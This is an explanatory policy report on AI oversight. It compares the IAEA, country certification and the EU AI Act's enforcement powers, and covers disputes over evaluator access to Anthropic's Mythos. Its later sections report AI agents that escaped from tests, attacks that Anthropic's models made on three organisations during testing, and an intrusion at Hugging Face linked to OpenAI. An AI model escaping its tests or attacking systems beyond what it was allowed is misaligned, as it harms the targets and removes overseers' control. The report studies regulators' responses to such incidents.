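The British government had already been looking for other partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute reached an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. These countries can share staff and methods, but not access to American models.

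Evaluators don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator that lost access to closed models could still learn roughly what they can do, but several months late.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would copy

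In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect systems and require audits. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has very different powers in each of its two main tasks relevant to this idea.

| | Nuclear material | Safety of power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To detect the diversion of material to weapons | To prevent accidents |
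| Rules | Binding agreements, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of states without nuclear weapons | Voluntary standards, plus a 1994 convention that relies on peer review |
| Visits | Inspectors have a legal right of access | By invitation |
| If a state falls short | The IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council | The IAEA can advise it to improve |

A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. IAEA inspectors then compare the records with the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", for example 8 kilograms of plutonium, early enough for other governments to react. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors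 wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Even here the agency cannot punish anyone. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the board reported the refusal to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Governments had a chance to strengthen the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety role after the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. That June the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that its experts check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Diplomats said the United States, China and India were among the countries that resisted compulsory reviews. The action plan that governments adopted in September only encouraged them to host voluntary reviews.

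Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to include stricter safety goals, but in 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The EU, however, had made regular peer reviews compulsory for its own members in 2014.

Governments weakened a proposal within months of a disaster, which is good evidence that they agree more easily if an international body cannot compel them. It does not show that the agency's weakness delayed compulsory action, because national authorities already had powers over their reactors, and Germany shut its oldest ones within days of the accident.

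Like the IAEA in its voluntary work, AI evaluators judge whether a complicated product is safe. Inspectors of nuclear material have the simpler task of checking whether a known quantity is still where it should be. The closest equivalent in AI would be to count advanced chips and monitor how large data centres use them. That might reveal a secret training project, but it would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Someone who stole the model could also copy it without moving any chips.

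The nuclear rules are also lenient toward the leading powers. The United States and China accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The same two countries lead in AI, so an AI agency that gave them this exemption would have little left to inspect.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies or models.

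1. The organisation sets standards for how a country must oversee AI development.
2. It checks whether each country has suitable laws and applies them. National regulators deal with the companies, so the organisation does not need to see their secrets.
3. Participating countries ban imports of goods that contain AI, or that companies made with its help, from countries without a certificate. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

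The proposal draws on the international bodies for shipping and civil aviation as well as on the Financial Action Task Force's lists. The organisation would have no enforcement power of its own, because its members would apply the penalties through their trade laws.

Aviation shows that this can work. In January 2014 the US aviation authority decided that India's regulator did not meet international safety standards, and barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

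AI would be harder than aircraft, because customs officers can identify an aircraft but cannot tell whether somebody designed a spreadsheet or a car part with an AI model's help. Certification would also require laws that many countries lack. The United Kingdom would probably fail certification at present, since nobody there can compel a developer to submit a model or stop its release.

The United States would probably fail for the same reason. Other countries would then have to give up American software and cloud services to enforce the rules. India needed access to American airports more than the United States needed Indian airlines, but in AI most countries depend on the United States.

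## The European Union: an AI regulator with powers that relies on standards written by others

The European Union can fine an AI developer that refuses to let officials test its model. The AI Act of 2024 created this power, and the Commission's AI Office has applied it to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. Their developers must document them, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

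A separate part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or helps to run a medical device. The EU relies on private organisations to write the technical standards for these systems, and on a voluntary code for general-purpose models.

### The dispute over binding rules in 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2023, when Parliament and the national governments seemed close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy objected. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two young AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules.

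The final talks in December took more than 35 hours over three days. The governments accepted binding duties and fines, but the final text was softer than Parliament's version. The strictest duties covered only the most powerful models, developers could use a code of practice to show they complied, and the power to fine developers began a year after the duties did.

Three large governments had proposed a weaker alternative, which is fairly good evidence that including enforcement made agreement harder. But they objected to the duties as well as the penalties, and police use of facial recognition took up much of the final talks. Dropping enforcement might also have lost more support than it gained, because Parliament wanted binding rules and had to approve the law.

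The objections delayed the deal by only a few weeks. EU governments can usually pass a law by a qualified majority, and it takes at least four of them to block one. All 27 eventually supported the Act. The Financial Action Task Force decides by consensus, so it could not have outvoted three large members.

Leaving out technical detail made it easier for the legislators to agree. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and others must work out what that means for a system that reads X-rays.

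### From suspicion to sanction

The Commission publishes the AI Act online article by article. A case against the developer of a general-purpose model can go through five steps.

1. The AI Office starts to suspect a problem. It may have noticed something itself, or received a complaint from a company that builds on the model, a tip from a whistleblower, or an alert from the scientific panel under Article 90.
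2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or if there may be a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the national governments. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.
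4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that has broken the rules intentionally or through negligence, withheld information, refused access or ignored a requested measure. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

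The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million, which is 15 percent of its turnover.

The European Commission does not have to use these steps. On its help pages for companies, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

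The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators can request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This can include the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are the most valuable thing a thief could steal. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would let the developer watch the tests. The British institute, by contrast, has to negotiate for its access.

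The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court, arguing that the Commission has given itself a new power. None of the articles listed above mentions interim measures, and the Act lets the Commission add only "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines.

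### An alert from sixty experts

The scientific panel is an expert body without enforcement powers, but it works beside an authority that has them. According to the European Commission, its 60 experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. They must be independent of AI developers.

The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to Springlex's copy of the rule, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use its powers, but Article 90 does not oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

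This arrangement resembles the one that the Ada Lovelace Institute and a House of Commons committee want for Britain, but the experts still depend on the regulator's willingness to act.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet, but it has influenced the Commission less formally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss AI agents that had escaped from tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it questioned the two companies. An alert would have added little there because the incidents were already widely known. It would matter more if the experts noticed a danger that a developer had missed or kept quiet about.

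### Technical standards that ran late

For high-risk AI systems, the EU uses a method it has long applied to products such as toys and lifts. The law sets broad requirements, and European standards organisations write the technical details. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that it meets those requirements.

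The standards for AI come mainly from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. They cannot enforce anything. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards by April 2025 on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025.

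The work ran late for several reasons. The Commission made its request more than a year before the legislators finished the Act, so the drafters worked from a text that kept changing. Existing international standards were of limited help because they mostly dealt with risks to an organisation's own goals, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The drafters were largely volunteers, many of them employees of companies the standards would affect, and they had to reach consensus among delegations from many countries.

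In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the delay would have depended on whether the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready. The final law set fixed dates instead, as *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) also reports.

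| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The late standards partly explain the postponement. Without them, a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. But the standards were already overdue in July 2025, when the Commission publicly refused to pause the Act. It changed its position within months, after more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay, the US government had attacked EU technology rules, and the Commission had made cutting regulation a priority. Many governments had also failed to name the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

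The Commission could instead have written "common specifications" itself, which the Act allows if the standards organisations miss their deadline. That would have taken time and experts it may not have had. The delay in the standards probably made some postponement hard to avoid, but political pressure made a long one much easier to choose.

The EU, which has enforcement powers, had to wait for a standards body that has none. The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule.

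### The code of practice

The AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code of practice for general-purpose models, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. The experts published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign that chapter promise, among other things, to assess a model's risks before release and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

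*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to show that it does. In guidelines that Christoph cites, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under the code when it decides on a fine.

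The early code for credit rating agencies was also voluntary, but an agency that ignored it faced no penalty in Europe. A developer that ignores the AI code may still face a penalty under the AI Act. This gives developers a good reason to sign, but it also makes the code's content more important to them, so Fearon would expect them to bargain harder over it.

### The dispute over Mythos

The EU could demand little of Anthropic before its powers applied. When the company introduced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to about 40 partner organisations, most of them American, and to Britain's AI Security Institute, while the Commission had to ask for access.

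OpenAI gave the EU access to its cybersecurity model in May, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission. In late May it proposed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos, but the two sides then argued about the terms. According to the Lithuanian site diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, one open question was how much access the model would give Anthropic to the EU's systems. The US export controls in June further complicated the talks.

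The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that by September there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

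The Commission's powers may have had little to do with the agreement, which came five weeks after they took effect. Article 92 lets the Commission test a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. ENISA helps Europe defend its networks and does not enforce the AI Act. Anthropic could also have argued that it had not put such a restricted model on the European market, and a European order would not have released the company from American law.

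The British institute had no legal powers, but it got access to Mythos months before ENISA did. Skilled staff and good relations with the developer seem to have helped more than a law that was about to take effect. They did not guarantee access, since the institute was also left waiting for Mythos 5.1.

### The first requests and the escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the office.

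Some of the requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine one that does not.

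In October the office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic about attacks its models had made on three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

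Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission holds that this exemption ends when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to an official quoted by Punto Informatico. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise from "development" as well as from use.

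Both readings have some support in the text. The exemption would make little sense if the Act covered every laboratory test, but the word "development" in Article 55 would mean little if the Act covered none. The developers' case is weaker for any model they were already selling in Europe. They may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events in July, before it gained the power to impose fines, although the duties had applied to new models since August 2025.

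### Too slow for a crisis?

The Commission received the two companies' answers more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained in July that Europe had responded to the attack with "silence", Soares reports.

A fine would take much longer. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The AI Office also has fewer people for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose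 models by 2030.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it shouldn't be judged by the speed of its fines, because in an emergency the Commission would use interim measures. These don't require it to finish an investigation or give the developer 21 days to answer preliminary findings. It could order them within days if it already had the evidence. The slower procedure also protects companies from the kind of order that Anthropic received in June. The industry thinks even the EU's safeguards are too weak, and CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models during evaluations.

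The Commission has never used interim measures against an AI developer, so this reply is hard to test. Interim measures also require an apparent breach of the Act, but a developer could follow every rule and still be dangerous, as Lehman Brothers was while meeting its capital requirements. The Commission could use Article 93 in such a case, but it would normally have to evaluate the model first.

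A sales ban in Europe would not stop an unsafe test in California. The Commission could threaten to keep a developer's models out of the European market until the developer made its tests safer, and few developers would want to lose that market. But President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google, and he would probably retaliate.
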